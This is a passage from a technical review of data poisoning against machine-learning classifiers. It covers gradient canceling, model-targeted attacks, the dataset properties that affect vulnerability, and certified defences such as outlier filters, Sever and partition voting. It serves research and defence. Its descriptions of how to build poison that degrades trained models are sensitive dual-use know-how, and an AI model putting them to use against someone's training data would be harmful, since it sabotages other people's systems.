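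τ can be high even for a target that does no harm. Lu and colleagues give an example with three clean points on a line, a negative at 0 and positives at −1 and 1. Ordinary training produces a model that ignores the input and gives every point a two-thirds probability of being positive. A target that raises this probability to four-fifths would classify every point as the original model does, yet its τ is 67%. The attacker can reach this target by adding two positives at 0, so that four of the five points are positive.

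Attackers can lower τ by halving all the weights of a linear target classifier, which leaves its answers unchanged but makes it less confident. For logistic regression on MNIST, this reduced the two-class τ from 115% to 54% and raised the accuracy drop at ε = 3% from 22.97 to 44.11 points. At ε = 100% the drop was 79.55 points, more than the target would have caused. On the convolutional network, halving the weights raised the 3% drop from 9.55 to 12.03 points.

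### Neural networks

For neural networks, an attacker below the proven threshold can't reach the target model, but one above it may also fail. The formula uses only the gradients of the network's last layer, reduced to a single number, whereas reaching the target requires the gradients of every weight in every layer to cancel. Even then, a zero gradient only means that training would stay at the target if it started there. The victim starts from random weights, so training may settle on a different model.

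The attacker also needs the clean training data and the victim's architecture to compute g(μ), which puts gradient canceling in the training-only tier. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming this knowledge is often unrealistic.

A developer has this information, so the threshold may be more useful for defence. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* uses it to estimate how hard it is to make a model misclassify one test image. The method moves the clean model's weights in a single gradient step just large enough to change its prediction for that image, then computes τ for the new weights. This gives a lower bound on the poisoning ratio needed to reach those weights, and computing it doesn't require running an attack. Like the original threshold, the bound doesn't rule out other weights that would misclassify the same image.

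### Keeping poisoned images within the normal range

The theory allows any input, but a real image file can't contain a pixel brighter than white. Lu and colleagues clipped their poison to the range of the clean MNIST images, which reduced the convolutional network's accuracy loss from 9.55 to 5.87 points at ε = 3% and from 23.80 to 13.32 points at ε = 100%. Logistic regression and the three-layer network also lost roughly half as much accuracy as they did without clipping. The clipped attack still lowered the convolutional network's accuracy about five times as much as TGDA did.

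They report clipped results only for MNIST, and limiting pixel values seems to matter much more on CIFAR-10. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) let the attacker replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%) but required valid pixel values. Gradient canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference from the published result to this requirement, though the networks and training routines also differed. Replacing images instead of adding them probably doesn't explain the difference, because it made gradient canceling slightly stronger in a test on MNIST.

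Their own attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 78% under the same limits. It is a bilevel attack that uses no target parameters and computes exact gradients by unrolling the entire training run. To save memory, it stores only a few intermediate states and reruns parts of training to recover the others.

This comparison somewhat favours the new attack. It could change labels as well as images, which gradient canceling did not do in Lu and colleagues' tests. The researchers also altered the victim's training routine, which a real attacker can't control, to make these gradients more useful. When they put the same poison into an ordinary training routine, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. A drop of 10.2 points from 2.5% poison is still a strong result, and it shows that gradient canceling did poorly with valid pixels because it failed to find much more harmful poison that was possible within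 that limit.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) reports even greater damage. The attack starts with the malicious gradients that an attacker would send if they could tamper with training updates directly, then constructs data points that produce similar gradients. In a worst-case setting, poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced neural networks to random guessing. This result shows what data poisoning can do in principle and does not estimate what an ordinary attacker would achieve.

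### Frozen feature extractors

If the victim trains only a final linear layer on a frozen pretrained network, the target parameters are just that layer's, and the attacker has to cancel only its gradient. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* tested this on CIFAR-10 with two frozen networks, a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 without labels and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset. The table gives accuracy drops at ε = 3%.

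| Attack | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient canceling, no limits | 29.54 | 39.35 |
| Gradient canceling, with limits | 2.50 | 4.40 |
| TGDA, with limits | 2.19 | 3.32 |
| Feature matching | 6.30 | 21.53 |
| Feature matching, out-of-range images removed | – | 7.21 |

Without limits, the poisoned images had values about 100 times larger than clean ones for the first network and 290 times larger for the second. They looked like noise, and a simple range check would catch them. The limits in the second row clip the values and penalise images that differ a lot from the originals.

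The final layer itself is easy to poison. When the attacker could choose the features that enter this layer, instead of the images, accuracy fell by 36.61 and 43.02 points, almost as much as with the target parameters. It is harder to find an ordinary-looking image that the frozen network turns into those features.

Feature matching works in stages. The attacker picks a bad final layer, uses gradient canceling to find harmful features, and pairs each with the clean image whose features are closest. They then adjust that image so that its features come close to the harmful ones but it still looks similar to the original. With the ImageNet network, 181 of the 1,500 poisoned images fell outside the normal range. Removing them cut the drop from 21.53 to 7.21 points, so about two-thirds of the damage depended on images that a victim could easily filter out. On a vision transformer, a more recent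 type of network, the drop after the same filtering was 6.33 points.

The paper concludes that a model is easier to poison when its features come from a different dataset. The evidence is suggestive, but the two networks also differed in size and in how they were pretrained.

### Adding one point at a time

An earlier model-targeted attack has a stronger guarantee but covers fewer models. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) studies convex models, such as linear SVMs and logistic regression, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The attacker trains a model on the current data, finds the permitted point where its loss exceeds the target model's by the most, adds that point to the training set, and repeats. Each added point raises the current model's total loss by more than the target's, which pushes training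 toward the target.

Suya and colleagues proved that the trained model converges to any target that some training set could produce. After T poisoned points, the largest remaining difference in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to (log T)/T. Gradient canceling has no comparable guarantee for neural networks, but it avoids retraining after every point, which would be very slow on a large network.

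They also derived a lower bound on the number of poisoned points. Suppose another model has a total loss on the clean data that is D lower than the target's, and each permitted poisoned point raises that model's loss by at most M more than it raises the target's. Leaving aside the penalty on complexity, the attacker needs at least D/M poisoned points, because with fewer the other model would still have the lower total loss. If D is 500 and M is 2, the attacker needs at least 250 points. Unlike τ, this bound accounts for the limits on inputs, but it is harder to compute. Suya and colleagues could calculate it for SVMs but not for logistic regression.

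The table shows the results for linear SVMs on two datasets. MNIST 1–7 has 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, which a pretrained network converted into features. The clean models had error rates of 1.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 1.5% on Dogfish.

| Dataset | Error after poisoning | Points used | Lower bound | ε used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 5.4% | 1,737 | 874 | 13% |
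| MNIST 1–7 | 9.8% | 5,458 | 3,850 | 42% |
| MNIST 1–7 | 14.1% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 48% |
| Dogfish | 10.2% | 32 | 15 | 1.8% |
| Dogfish | 18.0% | 89 | 45 | 4.9% |
| Dogfish | 28.3% | 169 | 83 | 9.4% |

The attack used at most about twice as many points as the lower bound, so a better search for the same target could reduce the number by about half at most. A different target with the same error rate might need far fewer points. Suya and colleagues chose their target with a simple heuristic, and found that targets with a lower loss on the clean data are easier to reach.

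The required poisoning ratio varies between datasets by much more than a better search reduces it. With the same attack and type of model, raising the error to about 10% took a poisoning ratio of 42% on MNIST 1–7 and 1.8% on Dogfish.

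## Why some datasets are much easier to poison

The gap between MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish appears across different attacks. In 2023, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks on undefended linear SVMs and logistic regression at ε = 3%. Against the SVMs, the best attack added less than 4 percentage points of error on the digit pairs 1–7 and 6–9, about 9 points on Dogfish, and more than 30 on Enron, a set of legitimate and spam emails. The four attacks mostly did similar damage on any one dataset, so the dataset mattered much more than the attack.

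The influence attack follows the gradient of the victim's loss, like the bilevel attacks described earlier. The other three are the min-max attack, the model-targeted attack, which adds one point at a time, and the KKT attack, which searches for samples that make a chosen bad model satisfy the conditions for a minimum. For these three, the researchers prepared target models with error rates from 5% to 70% and kept the best result. The attacker knew the training data, the test data and the learning algorithm, but had to keep every feature within its normal range.

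For the Dogfish figure, Suya and colleagues counted errors on the test and clean training photographs together, because the poison exploited quirks of the test photographs. This was possible because the attacker could see the test data and the dataset is small. The poisoned model misclassified 31.8% of the test photographs but only 6.5% of the clean training photographs. On the test photographs alone, Dogfish would look about as vulnerable as Enron.

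### Weak attacks or robust data?

If four attacks fail on a dataset, the dataset may be robust, or all four may have missed some better set of poisoned samples. To separate these explanations, Suya and colleagues defined an optimal poisoning attack. Let C be the feasible set and h_P the model that the victim trains on the clean set S together with the poisoned set P. An optimal attack solves

maximise over P: Pr[h_P(x) ≠ y], with P ⊆ C and |P| ≤ ε|S|,

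where (x, y) is a new clean example. By definition, no attack within the same limits can cause more error.

An optimal attack also never gets weaker as the poisoning ratio ε grows, provided the feasible set contains the clean data. An attacker can use any extra samples to imitate the existing mixture of clean and poisoned data, which leaves the trained model unchanged. On Enron, several attacks did less damage at higher poisoning ratios, so they can't have been optimal.

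Nobody knows how to compute the optimal attack for a real dataset of this size. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that the narrower problem of measuring a dataset's robustness to label changes is NP-complete for linear classifiers, even when the attacker cares about only one test input. Suya and colleagues instead studied an idealised version in which the training set is infinitely large. They proved that the error caused by the optimal attack on a finite training set approaches the error in the idealised version as the set grows, if the loss is strongly convex and the error changes smoothly with the model's parameters.

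### Separation, spread and room for poison

The prediction of a linear classifier with weights w depends on an input x only through w·x, so Suya and colleagues measured each dataset along the direction of the clean model's weights.

- Separability (Sep) is the distance between the average value of w·x in one class and its average in the other.
- Spread (SD) is the standard deviation of w·x within the classes, computed from their average variance.
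- Projected size (Size) is the largest value of w·x in the feasible set minus the smallest.

Doubling w and b would double Sep, SD and Size without changing any prediction, so the comparison between datasets uses the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. High values should mean that a dataset is hard to poison. On MNIST 1–7, Sep/Size is 0.23, so the range available to poisoned samples is about four times the distance between the class averages. On Enron, Sep/Size is 0.01, so the range is about a hundred times that distance.

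### A worked example with two bell curves

Suya and colleagues found the exact optimal attack for a simple case. Each input is a single number, the two classes are equally common, and each class follows a normal distribution with the same spread. The poison must lie between −u and u. The victim minimises the hinge loss, but the model's weight w must be 1 or −1, so the victim can only choose the position of the boundary and which side of it is positive. The best poison consists of points at −u labelled positive and points at u labelled negative.

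Suppose the spread is 1, ε is 3% and u is 60. If the class centres are at −1 and 1, the correct classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.40 on clean data. Its loss on each poisoned point is 61, which adds 0.03 × 61 = 1.83, for a total of 2.23. A reversed classifier, which labels low numbers positive and high numbers negative, has a clean loss of 2.01 and no loss on the poisoned points. Its total is lower, so training produces the reversed classifier, and the error rises from 15.9% to 84.1%.

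If the centres are at −5 and 5, the reversed classifier has a loss of 6.00 on the clean data alone, while the correct one still has a total loss of only 1.83. The attacker can't reverse the classifier, so it's best to put all the poison at one end and push the boundary sideways. This moves the boundary by about 2.4, and the classifier then misclassifies 0.3% of new inputs.

The table gives the error after the optimal attack for three sizes of the feasible set.

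| Class centres | Clean error | u = 20 | u = 60 | u = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| −5 and 5 | below 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.3% | above 99.999% |

Wide separation protects the second pair by making its classifier harder to reverse, but an attacker with enough room to place poison can overcome this protection. At u = 20, where the attacker can reverse neither classifier, error rises slightly less for the overlapping pair than for the well-separated one.

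The sudden jumps come from fixing w at 1 or −1. A real SVM can also shrink its weights to reduce the large loss on extreme poisoned points. This brings the scores of clean points closer together, so a small shift of the boundary misclassifies more inputs. When Suya and colleagues let w vary in simulations with 10,000 training points, the error rose gradually as the feasible set grew, and rose more when the classes were more spread out.

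### An upper limit for any dataset

For real data, Suya and colleagues proved only a limit on the damage, which follows from three facts. The hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified input, so a model's error can't exceed its average clean loss. Adding the loss on the poison can only make the total larger. And the poisoned model has the lowest total loss of any linear model, so its total can't exceed that of the clean model on the same data. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, this gives

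error after poisoning ≤ clean model's loss on clean data + ε × (1 + Size),

provided that the clean model's boundary passes through the feasible set. High separability and low spread tend to reduce the first term, and a small feasible set reduces the second.

If the clean loss is 0.05 and Size is 4, for example, poisoning at ε = 3% can't raise the error above 20%. If Size is 40, the formula gives a limit of 128%, which is uninformative because error can't exceed 100% anyway.

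Using a better comparison model than the clean one can tighten the limit. With this method, Suya and colleagues calculated approximate limits of 20.1% error for MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% for Dogfish, while the best attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. Dogfish has the higher limit, as expected, but both limits are far above what the attacks achieved. An undiscovered attack on MNIST 1–7 could still do several times as much damage as the known ones, so the theory doesn't prove that this dataset is robust at 3% poisoning.

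### How well the properties predict the damage

The table shows the results at ε = 3%, and the ratios are for the SVM. Adult is a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| Dataset | Clean error, SVM (%) | Added error, SVM (points) | Added error, logistic regression (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
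| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios roughly separate the datasets by how easy they are to poison. Poisoning added about 3 points of error or less on datasets with a Sep/Size above 0.2, and over 30 points on the two Enron versions, which have by far the lowest ratios. Suya and colleagues class Adult as robust, although its SVM's added error of 3.2 points is just over the limit of 3 for robustness.

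Clean error is a poor guide to how easily a dataset can be poisoned. Filtered Enron is the Enron dataset without the 3% of emails closest to the clean SVM's boundary. Removing them cut the clean error from 2.9% to 0.2%, but poisoning did as much damage as before. Adult has a clean error of over 20%, and poisoning increased it very little.

Enron also shows that real data can differ greatly from the bell-curve example. For two equal bell curves, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would give a clean error of about 28%, but the SVM misclassifies only 0.2% of Filtered Enron. The large spread probably comes from emails far from the boundary on the correct side rather than from overlap between the classes.

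Adult fits the pattern only because the researchers computed the ratios from just the test points that the clean model classified correctly. On all the test points, Adult's Sep/SD falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. The restriction is reasonable, since an attacker can't add errors on points the model already gets wrong, but it makes the agreement less impressive. For logistic regression, Adult's Sep/SD is lower than Dogfish's even on the correctly classified points (4.62 versus 5.03), although poisoning increased Dogfish's error more.

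The seven datasets also come from only four sources, too few to estimate how much error to expect at a given ratio. Changing one dataset gradually gives better evidence of cause and effect. Suya and colleagues widened the allowed pixel range on MNIST 1–7 without changing the clean images, so Sep/SD stayed at 6.25.

| Largest allowed pixel value (normally 1) | Sep/Size | Added error, SVM (points) |
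|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 15.6 |

Real images can't have such pixel values, but the test isolates the effect of the feasible set. The damage grows more than sixfold across the rows although the number of clean samples needed to learn the task stays the same, so the Lethal Dose Conjecture doesn't account for the increase. A defence that removes extreme samples shrinks the feasible set and should reduce the damage.

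In another test, the researchers replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the added error rose from 2.4 to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell by about half, so this test can't show how much of the increase in error came from the drop in Sep/SD.

### Groups within a dataset

The same properties help explain attacks on part of the data. Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, generated 1,430 two-dimensional datasets that varied in class separation and label noise. They divided each dataset into clusters and looked for the smallest ε that would make a linear SVM misclassify half of one cluster's negative examples.

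Clusters in poorly separated datasets were easier to attack on average. In one such dataset, attacking even the hardest cluster took an ε of only 3.5%. In a well-separated one, the required ε ranged from about 5% to 36%, even though some clusters were similar in size and distance from the boundary. The best predictor was how much the loss on clean data had to rise for a model to misclassify the cluster. If a cluster is surrounded by other points of its own class, moving the boundary across it also misclassifies its neighbours, and their loss pulls the boundary back.

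Rose and colleagues found the same relationship on Adult, where small differences between groups could change how hard they were to attack. Attacking female clerical workers listed as "not in family" took an ε of about 7%, compared with 2% for those listed as "unmarried". Some groups can therefore be much easier to harm than a robust overall result suggests.

### Better features

A developer can choose the features that a classifier receives, even without control over how people write the digit 4. Suya and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and ships. They took features from LeNet, an early, simple image network, and from a ResNet-18 at several stages of its training, then trained linear classifiers on them. The attacker had to keep each feature within the range found in clean data.

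As the features improved, both ratios rose and poisoning added less error. The correlation between added error and each ratio was −0.98. But these networks' training data had included trucks and ships. When the researchers left out both classes, the correlations weakened to −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size, though longer training still helped. *NeurIPS 2023*, a summary on the research group's website, describes the findings as preliminary.

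Features with higher clean accuracy are not necessarily harder to poison. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, features learned from ImageNet were easier to poison than those learned from CIFAR-10 itself, although their clean accuracy was higher (93.0% against 89.7%). A vision transformer reached 98.9%, but at ε = 3% gradient canceling lowered its accuracy by 40.1 points without limits on the poison and by 4.3 points with them. The less accurate ImageNet network had almost the same losses.

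Pretraining gives clearer protection against error-minimising noise, and freezing the pretrained features increases that protection. In the same paper, with noise on every CIFAR-10 image, a network pretrained on CIFAR-10 lost 26.4 points when training kept adjusting its features and 7.6 when the victim trained only the final layer.

### Neural networks and more than two classes

The theory covers linear models, two classes and attackers who only add samples. With more classes, Suya and colleagues compared each pair separately and used the lowest ratios, since an attacker may concentrate on the weakest pair. Comparing one class with all the others grouped together misleadingly made CIFAR-10 look about as separable as MNIST with two small networks, although the CIFAR-10 network was about 70% accurate and the MNIST network more than 99%.

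For neural networks, they treated the output of the last hidden layer as the dataset and the final layer as a linear classifier. When they compared similar small networks, the dataset with the lower Sep/SD was easier to poison. TGDA raised the error by 1.1 points on MNIST, which had a Sep/SD of 4.58, and by 4.3 points on CIFAR-10, which had a Sep/SD of 0.24.

The prediction failed for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With this network, CIFAR-10's Sep/SD rose to 6.36 and its Sep/Size to 0.24. Both were higher than for the small MNIST network, so poisoning should have added less error on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Instead, gradient canceling added 13.7 points of error on CIFAR-10 and 9.6 on MNIST.

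This may not be a fair test of the ratios. The attacks in those results could use any pixel values, while Suya and colleagues computed Size from the range of clean features. In the tests that required valid pixels, gradient canceling did more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, as the ratios predict. But Engstrom and colleagues' attack did far more damage on CIFAR-10 than gradient canceling did within the same limits, so a fair comparison would need an equally strong attack on MNIST.

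## What defences and certificates guarantee

One objection to all these attacks is that indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy, so developers would notice it when they test the model and would not release it. Cinà and colleagues make this argument about outsourced training, where a customer gives its data to another company and gets back a trained model. The customer can test the model on data that the company never handled, and a model with reduced accuracy would fail. Cinà and colleagues note that this is largely why researchers have designed most indiscriminate attacks for victims who train or fine-tune a model themselves.

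The argument holds for those victims only if they have clean test data, know what accuracy to expect, can tell a drop from ordinary variation and have older data to go back to.

### Would the victim notice?

Developers often hold back test data from the same collection they train on, so the test set may contain poison too. If 3% of the test set is poisoned, the measured accuracy can differ from the clean test accuracy by at most 3 points, so a ten-point drop would still show. If 40% is poisoned, the test could hide most of the damage, because a network that has learned the pattern behind the false labels also scores well on test samples mislabelled in the same way.

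A separate set of trusted data avoids this problem. But *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that such data may be expensive or impossible to collect. An attacker may also compromise it, for example with clean-label samples that human checkers miss. A developer with plenty of trusted data could train on it alone. Trusted test data is therefore most useful to a developer who has enough to measure accuracy but too little to train on.

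Such a developer gets some protection without suspecting an attack. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) notes that a victim with no active defence would still keep the version of the model that had the best validation accuracy during training. That version can be much better than the final one, as it was with random label flips. The paper therefore recommends judging attacks by peak accuracy.

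It is harder to know what accuracy to expect on a new task than on a standard benchmark. Gradient canceling, the attack that makes poisoned gradients offset clean ones, lowered ResNet-34's accuracy on TinyImageNet from about 67% to 53%. A developer training on those photographs for the first time might see 53% and conclude that the task was difficult. A developer retraining an existing product can at least compare the result with the previous model's score.

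Small drops in accuracy are hard to recognise even with a previous score. On 1,000 test images, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 0.95 points. If a developer tests last month's and this month's models on different sets of 1,000 images, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. A larger test set reduces this uncertainty, but a real drop can also come from new kinds of input or honest labelling errors. The collapse of one rare class may not show in overall accuracy.

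A developer who notices the drop in accuracy still has to repair the model. Going back to older data requires dated copies and some idea of when the poison arrived. A first model has no earlier version, and a spam filter trained on last year's mail will miss some of this year's spam. While the developer looks for the cause, users may have no working model. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, compare indiscriminate poisoning to a denial-of-service attack. An attacker who wants to deny service may be satisfied if the operator notices the damage and switches the system off.

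The argument is therefore strong for attacks that cause a large, sudden drop in the accuracy of a product that its maker retrains often and tests on trusted data. It is much weaker for new tasks, or for attacks that lower accuracy by a point or two.

### Removing outliers

Data sanitisation tries to remove the poison before training. Steinhardt and colleagues studied a simple version for two classes.

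1. The defender computes the centre of each class, which is the average of its inputs.
2. They measure how far each sample lies from the centre of the class on its label. A "sphere" filter uses the ordinary distance, and a "slab" filter uses only the distance along the line between the two centres.
3. They discard samples beyond a threshold, for example the furthest 30%.
4. They train on the rest.

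The filter shrinks the feasible set of poisoned samples. If the classes are far apart, a sample labelled "7" has to look roughly like a 7 to pass the filter, which leaves the attacker few harmful samples to choose from.

Steinhardt and colleagues also worked out a limit on the damage from every attack that this filter allows. The argument is the one behind Suya and colleagues' limit for undefended models: the victim's trained model can't have a higher total loss than any fixed model w. This gives

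trained model's loss on clean data ≤ w's loss on clean data + ε × (w's largest loss on any permitted sample).

The defender can look for the w that makes the right-hand side smallest. If some model has a clean loss of 0.04 and a loss of at most 0.2 on any sample that passes the filter, then at ε = 30% the limit is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10, so an SVM's error can't exceed 10%.

The search for w also produces the poisoned samples of the min-max attack, and training on them shows how close a real attack comes to the limit.

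For linear SVMs at ε = 30%, the certified limit was 7% error on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, and none of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4%. Suya and colleagues' limits without a filter were 20.1% and 34.9% at ε = 3%. Even with the filter, poisoning at ε = 3% raised the error on IMDB, a set of film reviews, from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant features, which give the attacker more options.

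The limit assumes that the training set is large enough for the loss on it to approximate the loss on new data, and that discarding honest outliers does not change the model much. A bigger weakness is that the 7% and 10% figures assume an "oracle" filter that knows the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that includes the poison. With estimated centres, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets at poisoning ratios up to 5%, but at 30% their attack raised the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%.

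Koh and colleagues showed that attackers who take the filter into account can defeat a range of outlier filters. A filter's success against older attacks is therefore weak evidence that it will stop new ones.

### Limiting each sample's influence

Robust training changes the learning procedure to limit how much a few samples can affect the model. The simplest way is to cap the length of each sample's gradient. With a cap of 1, the gradients of 300 poisoned samples add up to a length of at most 300, however extreme the inputs are.

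Sever, a method from 2019, instead looks for samples that pull the model in an unusual direction.

1. The defender trains a model on all the data.
2. They compute each sample's gradient at that model and subtract the average gradient.
3. They find the direction in which the gradients vary most, and score each sample by how far its gradient extends along it.
4. They remove the samples with the highest scores and retrain. They can repeat the process if necessary.

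A sample that looks ordinary can still have an unusual gradient, and a small group of poisoned samples usually needs large gradients that point in similar directions.

In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested Sever against gradient canceling on MNIST. The table gives accuracy drops in percentage points. In the "clipped" columns, the attacker kept pixel values within the normal range.

| Model | ε | No defence | Sever | Clipped, no defence | Clipped, Sever |
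|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 22.79 | 12.81 | 11.28 | 9.66 |
| Three-layer network | 3% | 6.10 | 3.22 | 3.25 | 2.26 |
| Convolutional network | 3% | 9.55 | 5.55 | 5.87 | 4.36 |
| Convolutional network | 10% | 20.10 | 16.55 | 12.50 | 11.32 |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 23.80 | 21.05 | 13.32 | 12.51 |

At ε = 3%, Sever prevented about 42% of the convolutional network's accuracy loss. At ε = 100% it prevented only 12%, probably because the poisoned samples no longer stand out when they are as numerous as the clean ones. Clipped poison was harder for Sever to counter but did less damage without a defence. A defender who checks pixel ranges and uses Sever would therefore limit the drop at ε = 3% to 4.36 points, which is still above the added-error threshold and about four times the drop that TGDA caused with no defence.

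Sever had an advantage in these tests because it removed a number of samples set by ε, the size of the attack, which a real defender has to guess. The attacker also didn't design the poison to get past Sever.

Two other defences were less effective. At ε = 3%, removing the samples with the greatest estimated influence on the model reduced the convolutional network's drop from 9.55 to 8.57 points. MaxUp, which makes randomly altered copies of the training data and minimises the worst loss among them, reduced it only to 9.39.

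### Voting among separate models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that limits the damage by keeping parts of the training data separate.

1. The defender divides the training set into many parts that don't overlap. A hash function, which turns a sample's content into a fixed number, decides where each sample goes, so adding one sample doesn't move any others.
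2. They train a separate model on each part.
3. For a new input, every model votes for a class, and the class with the most votes wins.

An added sample goes into one part of the training data and can affect only the model trained on that part. Suppose 1,200 models vote on an image of a digit, with 620 votes for "4", 519 for "9" and 61 for other digits. The lead is 101 votes. At worst, each poisoned sample turns one vote for "4" into a vote for "9", which cuts the lead by two. After 50 poisoned samples, "4" still wins by 570 to 569. In general, a lead of 2k + 1 votes withstands k added samples, whatever those samples contain. With an even lead, the outcome may depend on the tie-breaking rule.

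Altering an existing sample can affect two votes, because the altered version may have a different hash and land in another part.

The guarantee covers one prediction at a time. For overall accuracy, the defender calculates the share of test inputs that the vote classifies correctly and by a large enough lead. Researchers call this share the certified accuracy, and no attack within the budget can push accuracy on the test set below it. Accuracy under the worst possible attack may be much higher, because an indiscriminate attacker has to use the same poisoned samples against every prediction.

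Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 added training images, or about 0.8% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half against only nine, or 0.018%. Splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into 1,200 parts leaves 50 for each model, which is enough to learn simple digits fairly well. Photographs require more examples, so the defender has to use fewer parts or accept models that often disagree.

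Lu and colleagues tested this defence against gradient canceling with ε = 0.8%, using 1,200 parts. The table gives percentages, except in the last column, which is in percentage points.

| Model | Clean accuracy, one model | Accuracy under attack, one model | Clean accuracy, voting | Accuracy drop under attack, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.35 | 84.10 | 91.33 | 4.68 |
| Three-layer network | 98.04 | 95.79 | 94.65 | 1.29 |
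| Convolutional network | 99.13 | 96.36 | 95.53 | 1.66 |

The attack lowered the undefended convolutional network's accuracy by 2.77 points. Voting lowered it by 3.60 points even without an attack, so voting did more harm than the attack. The same was true of the three-layer network. For logistic regression, voting lowered clean accuracy by only about one point and reduced the attack's damage by 3.57 points.

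In return for lower clean accuracy, the defender gets a guarantee that also covers stronger attacks that nobody has invented yet. But for the convolutional network, the guarantee covered the predictions on only 47% of the test images. Using 3,000 parts raised this to 50% and lowered clean accuracy further, to 93.15%.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) varies this design by splitting the data into smaller parts and using each sample to train several models. A poisoned sample can then affect several models' votes, but the total number of models grows in proportion. The sets of models that different samples can affect overlap, so the defender can often prove a stronger guarantee. Bagging trains each model on an independently drawn random subset. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023)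 describes its guarantees as holding with a stated probability.

Wang and colleagues showed that if their Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that each model uses the most data-efficient learner. If such a learner needs n samples to get an input right, a clean training set of N samples can support about N/n voters. An attacker has to corrupt a number of voters proportional to N/n, which matches the conjectured limit for any defence.

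That limit is a problem for large datasets. An attacker could replace about 40,000 images in LAION-400M by buying expired domains. To withstand even that many added images, a prediction would need a lead of 80,001 votes, so the defender would have to train at least 80,001 models.

### Certificates for flipped labels

If the attacker can change only labels, the defender can trust the inputs and prove stronger guarantees. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld et al., 2020) uses this for linear classifiers. Its method returns the label the classifier would predict most often if each training label were randomly flipped with probability q. Because this randomization already makes the labels noisy, a few flips by an attacker make little difference.

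Let p be an upper limit on the probability that the random flips change the answer to a particular other class, taking the worst such class. The prediction then withstands r adversarial flips as long as

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))).

If p is 0.001, the formula certifies one flip at q = 10% and 34 flips at q = 40%. More noise gives a stronger guarantee for the same p, but it also makes the classifier's answers less stable, which raises p. For these classifiers, another formula bounds p, so the defender doesn't have to train thousands of models to estimate it.

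Levine and Feizi also adapted voting to label flips. Each model learns general features from all the training inputs without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part of the data. The defender divides the data without looking at the labels, so a flip can't move a sample to another part.

This certificate assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (April 2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues instead calculated how many flips each model can withstand. They then found the set of models an attacker could change with the fewest flips to overturn the result. If most models need 30 flips each, overturning the overall vote takes many more flips.

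Computing the exact number of label flips needed to change a prediction is usually too slow for neural networks. But as a network's layers become infinitely wide, its training becomes equivalent to a simpler method whose score is a weighted sum of the training labels. In the settings used here, flipping labels doesn't change the weights in that sum, so the best attack on a two-class model is to flip the most influential labels first.

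Suppose five training samples contribute 4, 3, 3, 2 and −2 to the score for the current answer, a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. Flipping the label worth 4 lowers the total to 2, and also flipping one worth 3 lowers it to −4, which changes the answer. No single flip can lower the total below 2, so the prediction is guaranteed to withstand one flip but not two.

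The table shows the median number of flips that correct predictions were certified to withstand when the voters were trained with a strongly regularised regression loss.

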